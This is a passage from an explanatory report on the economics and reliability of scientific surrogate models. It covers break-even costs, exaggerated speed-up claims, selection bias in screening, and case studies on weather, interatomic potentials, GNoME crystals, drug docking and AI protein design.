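| Universal interatomic potential | About 500 million structures for UMA | Disagreement within a committee |
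| Learned weather model | About 324,000 hourly snapshots for FourCastNet 3 | Spread among repeated forecasts |

### The cost of n answers

The full cost of using a surrogate has three parts:

cost of n answers = training runs × cost per run + training + n × cost per query

Without the surrogate, the same answers would cost n × cost per run. The two totals are equal at the break-even point:

break-even n = (training runs × cost per run + training) ÷ (cost per run − cost per query)

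Suppose a surrogate needs training data from 10,000 simulation runs at $100 each, plus $50,000 for training, and each query then costs $0.01. The upfront cost is $1,050,000. Each query that replaces a simulation run saves $99.99, so the surrogate breaks even after about 10,500 queries.

| Queries | Cost per answer | Compared with $100 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,050 | 10.5 times as expensive |
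| 10,501 | $100 | the same |
| 100,000 | $10.51 | 9.5 times cheaper |
| 1 million | $1.06 | 94 times cheaper |
| 105 million | $0.02 | 5,000 times cheaper |

A single query takes 10,000 times less compute than a run, but a forecaster who applied that figure to a project with a million queries would overstate the saving about a hundredfold. Even a project with 105 million queries would get only half the 10,000-fold reduction.

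Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* that a surrogate breaks even only after it replaces more simulations than were run to train it, if each training simulation takes at least as much compute as the one it replaces. Training the model itself often takes little compute by comparison. *Data-Driven Surrogate Modeling Techniques to Predict the Effective Contact Area* (2025) measured a break-even point of about 15,893 simulations for a surrogate that predicts how much of two rough surfaces touch. Nearly all of that compute went into generating the data, and tuning the model took only as much as 14 simulations.

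A surrogate breaks even much sooner if its training data already exist. In the illustration, free training runs would lower the break-even point to about 500 queries. AlphaFold had this advantage. The Protein Data Bank's 130,000 or so unique structures would cost about $13 billion to determine at roughly $100,000 each, and other people had paid for most of them over several decades. A forecaster who expects an AlphaFold for another field should check whether that field has a comparable archive and, if not, who will pay for one.

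Published costs also tend to leave out failed surrogates. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) states that its upfront cost covers reproducing the finished surrogate but not developing it.

### Two billion times faster

Kasim and colleagues report their largest speed-up for a climate simulation of soot and other particles in the air. One run of the simulation takes about 1,150 processor-hours. The surrogate is 110 million times faster on the same kind of processor, and over two billion times faster on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that most AI models run on. The change of hardware accounts for a factor of about 18.

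This surrogate took little computing to build because it has only three inputs and needed only 39 runs, or about 45,000 processor-hours. If training and queries use no computing, the surrogate reduces the computing needed for n answers by a factor of n ÷ 39. That factor is about 26 for a thousand answers and 26,000 for a million. Getting even half of the 110-million-fold gain would take about 4.3 billion queries. That is enough to try every combination of 1,600 values for each of the three inputs, which few studies would need.

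The X-ray case better shows how much time a research group would save in practice. To find which conditions could have produced a given spectrum, Kasim and colleagues needed 200,000 simulated spectra. The simulator took over 22 days to produce them, and the surrogate took a few seconds. At the simulator's rate, the 14,000 runs used to train the surrogate would take about a day and a half, and training took eight hours, so the whole job took about 1.9 days instead of 22, a speed-up of about 12. Analysing a second spectrum from the same kind of experiment would take only a few more seconds, doubling the overall speed-up to about 24.

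### Weather forecasts

FourCastNet 3 produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes on one GPU, and a 15-day forecast in one minute. The European weather centre's physics-based model takes about an hour for 15 days, so Bonev and colleagues estimate that FourCastNet 3 is about 60 times faster. They note that the hardware and resolution differ. The physics-based model ran on 96 processors, so comparing only run times leaves out the saving in equipment. But it used a much finer grid, with points about 9 kilometres apart instead of roughly 28, which makes the surrogate's speed advantage look larger than it would at equal resolution.

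Bonev and colleagues trained the model in three stages, using 89,600 GPU-hours in total. The longest stage used 1,024 GPUs for 78 hours. A weather service that made 50 forecasts twice a day would need less than two GPU-hours a day, so its forecasts would take about 147 years to use as much computing as the training did.

The surrogate can still save computing time overall fairly soon, because each forecast it replaces takes so much. If one GPU-hour counts as ten processor-hours, a rate invented for illustration, training takes 896,000 processor-hours. Each conventional forecast takes 96, so the surrogate breaks even after about 9,350 forecasts. At 100 a day, the service would reach that number in about three months. This estimate leaves out the work of assembling the historical weather data, which meteorologists had already done for other purposes.

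Weather suits surrogates unusually well because there are decades of consistent data and forecasters ask the same kind of question every day. FourCastNet 3 was also slightly more accurate than the physics-based forecasts by the usual measures, so users did not have to give up accuracy for speed.

### Forces between atoms

The computing time for a DFT calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms makes it take about eight times as long. With an interatomic potential, the time only doubles. Wood and colleagues say that such models cut a calculation from hours to less than a second.

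Generating the training data took far more computing than training the model. Of the five datasets used to train UMA, the one that covers molecules contains over 140 million DFT calculations. These took 6.6 billion processor-core-hours, or about 47 each, according to Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*. Berkeley Lab, which helped to build the dataset, says the calculations would have taken 1,000 typical laptops over 50 years. Meta ran nearly all of them on servers that would otherwise have stood idle, so they probably cost much less than that many core-hours normally would.

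Training the medium-sized UMA model took 129,024 GPU-hours, which *DPA4* (2026) cites as a barrier to building such models. Even if a GPU-hour cost as much as 100 core-hours, training would cost only 0.2% as much as the molecular data.

UMA would have to replace about 140 million DFT calculations to save as much computing as that dataset took. It could reach that number quickly, because simulating how atoms move takes one calculation per step and can take millions of steps. A recent version of the small UMA model runs 53 steps a second for a system of 100 atoms, so one GPU could do 140 million steps in about a month. But as with AlphaFold's structures, most of these are calculations that nobody would have run with DFT. The month of simulation therefore has some value, though probably much less than 6.6 billion core-hours.

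Later users need much less computation because Meta released both the data and the models. A group that studies one material can fine-tune a universal potential, which means training it a little further on examples from that material. Hänseroth and Dreßler say this usually requires a few hundred to a few thousand DFT calculations. The group then breaks even if its work would otherwise take thousands of DFT calculations, even though the first model needed hundreds of millions of examples.

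The compute needed to train and run these models is also falling fast. Matbench Discovery, a standard test, scores models from 0 to 1 on how well they pick out the stable crystals from about 250,000 hypothetical ones. The best score rose from 0.57 to 0.94 in about three years. The leader in November 2026 took 3,600 GPU-hours to train, and another top model took over 20,000. Hänseroth and Dreßler's small model scores 0.79 after 6.9 GPU-hours of training. For 10,000 copper atoms, it runs 920 times faster than MACE-OMAT-0, an established potential.

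That 920-fold gain is between two surrogates, so it lowers only the per-query term in the cost formula. It helps a great deal with very long simulations, but hardly at all when someone still has to generate training data. The 6.9 GPU-hours also exclude the DFT calculations used to build the public datasets, one of which contains 118 million of them.

### How speed-ups get inflated

The best evidence of exaggeration comes from fluid mechanics. Partial differential equations describe how air and water flow, and many researchers have trained neural networks to solve them faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional method, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had compared the network with a weak baseline.

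McGreivy and Hakim apply two rules. The comparison has to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the conventional method has to be efficient for that problem. Papers often break the first rule by comparing the network's speed with that of the very precise simulation that produced its training data. A conventional solver can run much faster on a coarser grid, so a network that is only as accurate as the coarse simulation should be compared with that simulation.

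Correcting this can reverse the result. Suppose that in the earlier illustration a coarser simulation is as accurate as the surrogate and costs $1 instead of $100. The break-even point rises from 10,500 queries to about 1.06 million. At a million queries, the surrogate costs $1.06 per answer, slightly more than the coarser simulation, though this was a 94-fold saving over the $100 simulation.

When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons using stronger baselines, the conventional method did better in seven. In the most cited paper, a thousandfold advantage shrank to sevenfold. Another network, originally reported as 24 times faster than the conventional method, was ten times slower than the stronger baseline.

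McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that disappointing results go unreported. Of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 80% mentioned speed or the computation required in the abstract. In a sample of 60 papers on a type of network that specialists know to be slower than conventional solvers, only 8% of abstracts mentioned either. A forecaster who averages published speed-ups is therefore averaging mostly successes.

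The review's search ended in April 2023 and left out weather and quantum mechanics, so the 79% figure is weak evidence about FourCastNet 3 or UMA. But more recent work on fluids and similar problems has produced similar findings. Huang and colleagues re-examined the main application in a well-known paper on neural solvers, where each query was 440 times faster than the conventional method. Including the time spent generating data and training, the speed-up was about 1.5. In their own test, on flow through porous material, a surrogate with errors below 1% had to answer more than 30,000 queries before the time it saved matched the time spent preparing it.

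Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, compared eight neural solvers with conventional ones of equal accuracy. On some fairly simple problems, the neural solvers had to be queried hundreds of thousands of times before they saved more computation than it took to create them. That number fell as the problems became harder, for example with more dimensions or more turbulent flow. This is encouraging, because scientists most need help with hard problems.

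Huang and colleagues got an apparently opposite result. Refining the grid from 64 to 512 points on each side raised the break-even point from about 30,000 queries to 900,000. The finer grid did not make the network more accurate, because the network's errors came from having too little training data. A coarse simulation that needed little computation could therefore still match the network, which now took more computation to train and run. The two results are compatible if the problems that favor a surrogate are those where even a rough conventional solution takes a lot of computation.

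Speed-ups can also mislead when the surrogate replaces only part of a simulation. If that part takes 10% of the running time, even an instant surrogate makes the whole simulation only 1.11 times as fast. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) reports a test in which a neural network calculated how neutrinos interact with matter inside a larger simulation. From start to finish, the simulation ran no faster than the original code. The paper's literature search found no published case in which replacing a minor part of a simulation had measurably sped up the whole.

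### Choosing the training runs

The most direct way to lower the break-even point is to train the surrogate on fewer simulation runs, since generating training data usually takes the most compute. Random sampling wastes many runs on regions where the output hardly changes. Kasim and colleagues found that DENSE did worst where a small change in the inputs changes the output a lot, and that such regions need more samples.

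Active learning uses the surrogate to choose its own training runs. Researchers first train it on a small random sample of simulation runs. They then run the simulation on the inputs where its predictions are least certain, retrain it, and repeat. They measure uncertainty by a Gaussian process's standard deviation or by how much predictions differ within a committee of models. These rounds resemble those of a self-driving laboratory searching for the best result, but the aim is to make the surrogate more accurate. A baker training a surrogate would therefore test even a recipe that is clearly bad for bread if its exact result were hard to predict.

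*Reducing the Long Tail Losses in Scientific Emulations with Active Learning* (2021) applied active learning to two of the DENSE cases, the X-ray spectra and a model of how galaxies cluster. The goal was to reduce the rare, badly wrong predictions that a low average error can hide.

Levine and colleagues did something similar on a much larger scale. They trained three models on about half of the data from each of three areas of chemistry, and used them, along with an existing potential, to simulate moving atoms. They then ran DFT calculations on some of the resulting arrangements, chosen at random and not by how uncertain the models were, and added the results to the dataset. This helped cover situations in which a model might go wrong.

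Suppose active learning cut the training runs in the cost illustration from 10,000 to 2,000. The upfront cost would fall to $250,000 and the break-even point to about 2,500 queries. At a million queries, each answer would cost 26 cents, a 385-fold saving instead of a 94-fold one. If active learning took five rounds and each needed a full $50,000 of training, the break-even point would be about 4,500 queries, still less than half the original figure.

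The fivefold reduction is an invented figure, and the real gain will depend on how unevenly the output varies. Active learning also takes longer if each round has to wait for the one before, whereas 10,000 random runs can all go at once. And because it relies on the surrogate's estimate of its own error, it will not send any runs to a region where the surrogate is wrong but estimates a low error. Researchers therefore still need a separate random sample for the final test.

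## When a surrogate's answer can replace an experiment

Even when a surrogate has passed the break-even point and costs less than the experiments, it can replace them only if its answers are accurate enough for their intended use. A surrogate that is accurate enough to shorten a list of candidate drugs may be far too inaccurate to replace the safety tests on one of them.

### Three sources of error

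A surrogate trained on simulations can be wrong about the world for three reasons. Its prediction may differ from the simulation, the simulation may differ from the laboratory result, and the laboratory result may differ from the outcome that matters. In the bakery, the surrogate might mispredict the simulated texture, the simulation might leave out the yeast, and the loaf that does best in the test kitchen might not sell.

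Published accuracy figures often measure only how closely a surrogate matches the simulation. Drug researchers, for example, use docking programs to simulate how well a molecule fits into a pocket on a protein, and the MolPAL software trains a surrogate to predict the docking scores. In a test on 99 million molecules, described in *Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning*, MolPAL found 89% of the 50,000 best-scoring molecules while docking only a small fraction of the library. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how many of those molecules would bind to the real protein. A molecule that binds in a test tube also may not help a patient. Even findings in live animals often fail to carry over to humans. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited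 animal research translated into randomised human trials.

Correlation measures each kind of agreement, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for perfect agreement. If the errors at each step are unrelated, the correlations multiply:

correlation with the outcome = (surrogate with simulation) × (simulation with laboratory) × (laboratory with outcome)

Suppose the three correlations are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.5. The surrogate's correlation with the outcome is then 0.29. Making the surrogate a perfect copy of the simulation would raise this only to 0.30, whereas a laboratory test with a correlation of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would raise it to 0.40. A surrogate trained directly on laboratory results, as AlphaFold was, avoids the simulation's errors but not the laboratory's.

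### Why the top score misleads

A candidate can get a high score because it is good or because the surrogate's estimate is too high. The top candidate in a long list usually got there for both reasons. Even if the surrogate's errors average zero across all candidates, its estimates for the top-scoring ones are too high on average.

Searching for the best candidate also pushes the surrogate outside its training data. Suppose a baker trains a surrogate on doughs with 60 to 80% water, and wetter doughs gave better loaves throughout that range. If the baker then searches for the recipe with the highest predicted quality, the search may return 110% water, which makes a batter. The surrogate was accurate on every dough the baker had tried, but it had no data on doughs that wet. Similarly, Coley (2026) writes in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* that top-scoring molecules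 designed by AI often underperform when chemists make them.

A simple model shows how much selection costs. Put the candidates' scores and their true quality on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If their correlation is ρ, then

true quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where the noise is unrelated to the score. Choosing the candidate with the highest score does nothing to select for helpful noise, so the noise still averages zero. That leaves

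expected true quality of the top pick = ρ × expected highest score among N candidates

The expected highest score is the expected maximum of N random draws from the bell curve. It grows very slowly with N.

| Candidates | Expected highest score | True quality at ρ = 0.4 | At ρ = 0.5 | At ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.63 |
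| 1 million | 4.86 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

Screening a million candidates with a surrogate at a correlation of 0.4 therefore works about as well as screening a thousand at 0.6. In both cases, the top pick is about 1.9 standard deviations better than average. But with a million candidates, the top pick's surrogate score is 4.9 standard deviations above average, so most of its apparent advantage is error.

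### Validity against throughput in drug discovery

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, developed this argument to explain why new drugs became more expensive to discover even as the tools for discovering them improved. By one estimate they quote, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year by the end of the 1990s. Their explanation centres on predictive validity, which they measure as the correlation between a test's results and the outcome that matters.

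In one model of drug discovery, every candidate drug has a test score and a true outcome, which are normally distributed and correlated. Researchers pursue the candidates whose scores exceed a threshold, and a candidate succeeds if its true outcome exceeds another threshold. The share of pursued candidates that succeed rises with the test's predictive validity, which is the correlation between score and outcome. It also rises with throughput, because screening more candidates lets researchers set a higher threshold for the score.

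For example, suppose 1% of all candidates would succeed, the correlation is 0.4, and researchers pursue the top thousandth. The model's equations give a success rate of about 14%. If researchers screen ten times as many candidates and pursue only the top ten-thousandth, the rate rises to 21%. If they instead find a test with a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 23%. Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many candidates, and sometimes as much as screening a hundred times as many.

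One good test works better than several mediocre tests in a row. Scannell and Bosley compared sequences of tests that each pass the top tenth of candidates. One test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for every good one it found. Two tests at 0.7 needed 33, and three at 0.6 needed 70, because each test also rejected some of the good candidates. Adding a test can make the final choices worse if it mostly repeats an earlier test's mistakes. Forecasters should therefore be wary of treating agreement among several models as strong evidence, especially if the models learned from the same data.

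The model does not show that predictive validity fell. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the most predictive disease models led to cures, after which researchers moved on to diseases with worse models. This is plausible, but they concede that nobody can measure predictive validity precisely, because that would mean giving many untested drugs to people. A difference of 0.1 is usually too small to detect, even though it is enough to outweigh the benefit of a new screening robot.

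The normal assumption also leaves out three things that matter in a large search. It treats the correlation as the same for ordinary and exceptional candidates, although surrogates tend to do worse on candidates unlike their training data. It treats a million candidates as independent draws, when many may be near-copies of each other. And it implies that extreme errors are very rare. Suppose a surrogate wrongly gives one candidate in 10,000 an absurdly high score. A search of 1,000 candidates has a 90% chance of including none of these. A search of a million will include about 100, and they will fill the top 100 places, so the larger search will give worse results.

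The bell-curve assumption can also be too pessimistic. If a few candidates are far better than a bell curve would predict, a wide search has more to find. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results.

### Predicting what genes do

Cell biology is a good test of whether a surrogate has learned anything useful. Biologists can switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are far too many combinations of genes to test, so several groups have trained large neural networks to predict the results.

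Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven such networks with very simple methods in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. The main dataset covered human leukaemia cells in which biologists had boosted the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. One simple method predicted each pair's effect by adding the measured effects of its two genes. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this method. They were also no better at spotting pairs with a surprising joint effect than a method that always predicted no change.

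In another test, the networks had to predict the effects of altering genes that were not altered in the training data. None was consistently more accurate than predicting the average effect in that data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to check the code, which makes it less likely that the poor results came from using the networks incorrectly. They acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

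Other groups found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from Pfizer, reported that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning methods. *Systema* found that three methods performed about as well as simple averages on ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reached a similar result on a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

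The main reply is that average error is a poor way to score the predictions. Altering one gene barely changes the activity of most others, so predicting the average for every experiment gives a small error, but it can't help a biologist choose which experiment to run. A network with the same average error might still rank the experiments usefully. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites newer benchmarks in which the networks do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

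The most encouraging result came from a simple linear model trained on the same kind of gene-altering experiments in a different cell type. It consistently beat every other method in the test of unseen genes, including the networks, which had been trained mostly on millions of unaltered cells. This suggests that better predictions will require many more gene-altering experiments, which automated laboratories could supply.

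### GNoME's crystals

In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that it had found 2.2 million new crystal structures using GNoME, a neural network that predicts which crystals are stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if no combination of competing crystals made from the same elements has lower energy. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) presented the discovery as roughly a tenfold increase in the number of known stable materials and listed about 380,000 of the new structures as the most stable.

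Google DeepMind (2023) repeatedly checked GNoME's predictions against DFT simulations during training, so it had good evidence of how well the surrogate matched the simulations. The dispute is about whether the simulations match laboratory results, and whether the predicted crystals are new or useful.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. They picked ten of the 380,000 at random and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known crystal. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. No one had shown that the listed compounds did anything useful. Cheetham and Seshadri did accept that the method produced credible chemical compositions.

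Their most important objection, which critics also raised against the A-Lab, is that a supposedly new ordered crystal may be a known disordered one. The DFT calculations assume absolute zero, where even very similar atoms can settle into a regular pattern. At the temperatures where chemists make crystals, those atoms usually mix at random.

Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all its claims and that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. In a Google DeepMind presentation, Aykol (2024) put the number at 736 and said that GNoME's predictions had helped chemists make new chlorides. The 736 are about 0.2% of the list, but that isn't a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

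Later work supports the objection about disorder. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, trained models on known crystals to predict whether a compound will be disordered. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) applied a model of this kind to three-element compounds. The model predicted disorder in 59 to 65% of those in GNoME and 35 to 39% of those in Alexandria, a rival database. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) calculated what happens when similar atoms swap places. In 18 of 23 GNoME crystals, the swaps took so little energy that the predicted pattern would not survive at room temperature. None of the ten real crystals tested had this problem. The 23 came from entries that already looked suspicious, so the share across all of GNoME is probably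 lower.

Another approach is to train a model to predict which crystals chemists could make. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used such a model to pick out 92,310 of 554,054 GNoME structures, or 17%. Schlesinger and Bartel (2026) explain that such figures are hard to check because chemists have no easy way to prove that a material can't be made, though they can prove that one can by making it.

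The best direct evidence is *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, in which Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that three other public databases listed as stable or nearly stable.

| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure, in a new compound | 3 |
| The predicted structure, but the compound or a close relative was already known | 3 |
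| A different ordered structure | 2 |
| A crystal with some of its atoms mixed at random | 11 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Unclear, but not the predicted structure | 4 |

The success rate is 9% if a compound has to be new and match the prediction, and 18% if it only has to match the prediction. Counting disordered versions of the predicted structure, as the A-Lab did, would raise the rate to 47%. The share of these compounds that can exist is probably higher than 18%, because Di Gianluca and colleagues used only one method, melting the ingredients together with an electric arc, and some of the failures might form under gentler conditions.

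Success rates also depend heavily on the kind of compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier group that made 15 of the 16 new compounds it predicted and attempted, all from one well-understood chemical family. Another group took a similar approach to sulfides and selenides and made none of 15. Filtering the 34 compounds with Jakob and colleagues' model, which needs only the chemical formula, would have helped. The model estimated a chance of disorder of 20% or less for all six that formed as predicted.

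### Larger libraries of molecules

Docking provides evidence on whether screening more candidates helps when the scores are imperfect. Chemical suppliers now offer libraries of billions of molecules that they have never made but could make on request. Researchers dock the whole library, order some of the best-scoring molecules and test whether they bind.

In the best-known example, Lyu and colleagues docked 138 million molecules to the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein in the brain. They had 549 made and tested, according to *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry*. The review *G protein-coupled receptors* gives the hit rate as 24% and says that it fell almost steadily as the docking scores got worse, which is strong evidence that the scores help predict which molecules bind. A later search for molecules that bind to a melatonin receptor had a hit rate of 39%.

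*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* directly compares two library sizes. Researchers docked 7 million molecules to a cannabinoid receptor, and later 2.6 billion. The larger library gave more potent molecules and a higher hit rate among the best-scoring molecules. Some of its hits also changed the receptor's activity, while none from the smaller library measurably did so. But the researchers had tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, which they acknowledge was too few for a firm comparison. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites several other studies in which hit rates and potency improved with library size.

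These results fit the simple formula. Going from 7 million candidates to 2.6 billion raises the expected highest score from about 5.2 to 6.2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation stays fixed, the top pick should therefore be about 19% further above average, which is useful but small for 370 times as much docking. The results also suggest that molecules with absurdly high scores have not yet crowded out the good ones in these libraries, although in principle they could.

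### OpenAI's protein designs

In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether a general-purpose language model could design new proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how GPT-6.2 used reasoning and code to design the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets involved in cancer or immune disease. Specialised biology models then helped turn the shapes into amino acid sequences and choose which ones to make.

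OpenAI's research partner, Onava, tested 322 of the proteins GPT-6 designed in the laboratory. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their target. Eighteen of those were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA, so the average across the five targets is a poor guide to how the model would do on a sixth.

GPT-6.2 did better when it started from a protein that already worked. When it redesigned the parts of small antibodies that bind their target, 128 of 182 versions (70%) still bound. When it wrote sequences for three entirely new shapes, 14 of 107 (13%) bound. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI's evidence against this includes two sequences for the same new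 shape that differed at 44 positions and both showed signs of binding.

Reported hit rates are higher for specialised models. Tamarind's *ESMFold2 and ESM-C*, a software vendor's blog post, reports a rate of up to 70% for small proteins designed with ESMFold2. But hit rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing them, and on how tightly a protein must attach to count as bound. A group that tests its best 20 designs will probably have a higher hit rate than one that tests its best 300, even if both use the same model.

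About 11% of the proteins that Onava tested bound to their targets, so the model is far too unreliable to replace the laboratory test. It can still save a lot of laboratory work. If, hypothetically, one random design in 10,000 would bind, finding 35 binders without the model would take about 350,000 tests instead of 322. Binding also doesn't show that a protein is useful, because a protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does.

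### The case for substitution

The best argument for relying on surrogates is that laboratory tests are imperfect too. To replace an animal study, a surrogate only has to predict what happens in people at least as well as the animal study does. For some diseases, animal studies predict human outcomes poorly, and a model trained on enough human data might do at least as well.

Surrogates can also make up for some of their errors by screening a very large number of candidates. The formula gives the number of perfect experiments on random candidates needed to find one as good as the top pick from a million predictions.

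| Surrogate's correlation with true quality | Perfect experiments that a million predictions match |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 24 |
| 0.6 | about 340 |
| 0.8 | about 12,000 |
| 0.9 | about 97,000 |

A million predictions from a surrogate at 0.4 can replace very few experiments on their own, but at 0.9 they would replace more than many laboratories could ever run. Improving a surrogate from 0.8 to 0.9 saves more experiments than improving it from 0.4 to 0.8. If AI greatly improves the best surrogates, the number of experiments they can replace could therefore rise very quickly.

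Even a weak surrogate is valuable if experiments follow it. Suppose a surrogate with a correlation of 0.4 picks the best 100 of a million candidates, and error-free experiments then find the best of those 100. The winner's expected quality is about 3.9 standard deviations above average, twice as far above average as the surrogate's top pick. Finding a candidate that good by testing at random would take about 12,000 experiments, 120 times as many.

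In some fields, simulation has already replaced most trials. Spacecraft navigators calculate a trajectory instead of finding one through trial launches. Chip designers simulate a circuit in detail before paying a factory to make it. The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992, and its weapons laboratories rely on simulations and smaller experiments instead.

These fields have reliable equations, inputs that engineers can measure, and decades of real results that show where the simulations work. Scannell and Bosley recommend that biologists adopt a term from physics, "domains of validity", for the range of conditions in which a model can be trusted. Newton's laws work for planets and fleas but not for electrons in atoms, and physicists know where to stop using them. For most surrogates in biology and chemistry, nobody yet knows where that limit is. Weather forecasters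 learn quickly because they can check every forecast against the real weather within days, but it can take a decade to learn a drug's outcome in patients.

### Checks for a forecaster

The most useful evidence is a blind prospective test, in which researchers record the surrogate's predictions before anyone runs the experiments and the people judging the results don't know those predictions. The test should include some randomly chosen candidates and a simple alternative method. Without them, an 11% hit rate could be a thousand times better than chance or only twice as good. Researchers should also define success in advance, because Di Gianluca and colleagues' results could give a hit rate of 9%, 18% or 47%, depending on the definition.

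Success on a computer test is much weaker evidence. When describing an earlier protein model, OpenAI said such tests are often of limited value because better scores may not make a model more useful in the real world.

The forecaster should separately check whether the surrogate's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the candidates it gives a 30% chance of working do work. This check should use the candidates that the search selected, because a surrogate can be well calibrated on average and still overestimate the chances of the candidates it ranks highest. If it gives each of its top 200 candidates a 40% chance and 22 of them work, the forecaster should expect about 11% of similar candidates to work in future, and should not assume even that rate for a new kind of target.

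Once there is a measured hit rate, a forecaster can convert predictions into experiments:

experiment-equivalents = experiments run × (hit rate among the surrogate's picks ÷ hit rate among random candidates)

For the D4 receptor, the results implied that about one molecule in 873 in the library would bind with a strength of at least one micromolar, a common standard for a promising start. Lyu and colleagues tested 549 molecules and found 30 that potent, or about one in 18. Finding 30 by testing molecules at random would have taken about 26,000 tests, or about 48 times as many. This probably understates what docking can do, because some of the 549 had poor scores and were included to show how the hit rate changed with score.

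Docking 138 million molecules was equivalent to running about 26,000 laboratory tests. A forecaster who counted each docking prediction as an experiment would therefore overstate the number of experiments about 5,000-fold. That figure doesn't account for how many of the potent molecules could become drugs.

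## How far more computing power improves simulation

A surrogate trained on simulations inherits their errors, and the usual way to reduce those errors is to simulate in more detail, which takes more computing power. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. But the computing power a simulation needs usually grows much faster than its detail, so a hundredfold increase in computing power allows far less than a hundredfold increase in detail.

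### The cost of detail

A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how the air in each cell affects its neighbours at each time step. Halving the width of the cells doubles their number in each horizontal direction, so there are four times as many. The time steps also have to be half as long, because the calculation breaks down if the weather can move too far across the grid in one step. The model therefore needs eight times as much computation, which means that computation rises with the cube of the resolution. *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024) explains this rule, and *Global Kilometer-Scale Simulations with ARP-GEM2* (2025) reports that the computation needed for one global model followed it down to cells 1.3 kilometres wide.

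If modellers also halve the height of the cells, the work doubles again, so the computing needed rises with the fourth power of the resolution. This matches the upper figure in *Machine Learning Emulation of Gravity Wave Drag in Numerical Weather Forecasting*, which is 16 times the computing for twice the resolution.

In general,

gain in detail = (growth in computing power)^(1 ÷ exponent)

If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year for five years, it would increase by a factor of 2.5^5, or about 98. If the computing a simulation needs rises with the fourth power of its resolution, that increase would allow a grid 98^(1/4) = 3.1 times finer, with 2.9-kilometre cells instead of 9-kilometre ones.

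In quantum chemistry, how quickly the computation grows with the number of atoms depends on the method. For density functional theory (DFT), it grows with the cube of the number of atoms, as Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*. Chemists who need more accuracy often use coupled cluster. In its standard high-accuracy form, the computation grows with the seventh power, so simulating twice as many atoms takes 128 times as long.

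The computation needed for molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move, grows only in proportion to the simulated time (an exponent of one). But each step covers about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating one microsecond takes a billion steps. At the small UMA model's speed of 53 steps a second for 100 atoms, this would take about seven months. The steps have to run in order, so running more simulations on more GPUs raises the throughput but doesn't make any one of them faster.

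| Simulation | Exponent | Work for twice the detail | What 98 times the computing power buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular dynamics, by simulated time | 1 | 2 times | 98 times as much simulated time in total |
| Weather model, horizontal grid only | 3 | 8 times | A grid 4.6 times finer |
| DFT, by number of atoms | 3 | 8 times | 4.6 times as many atoms |
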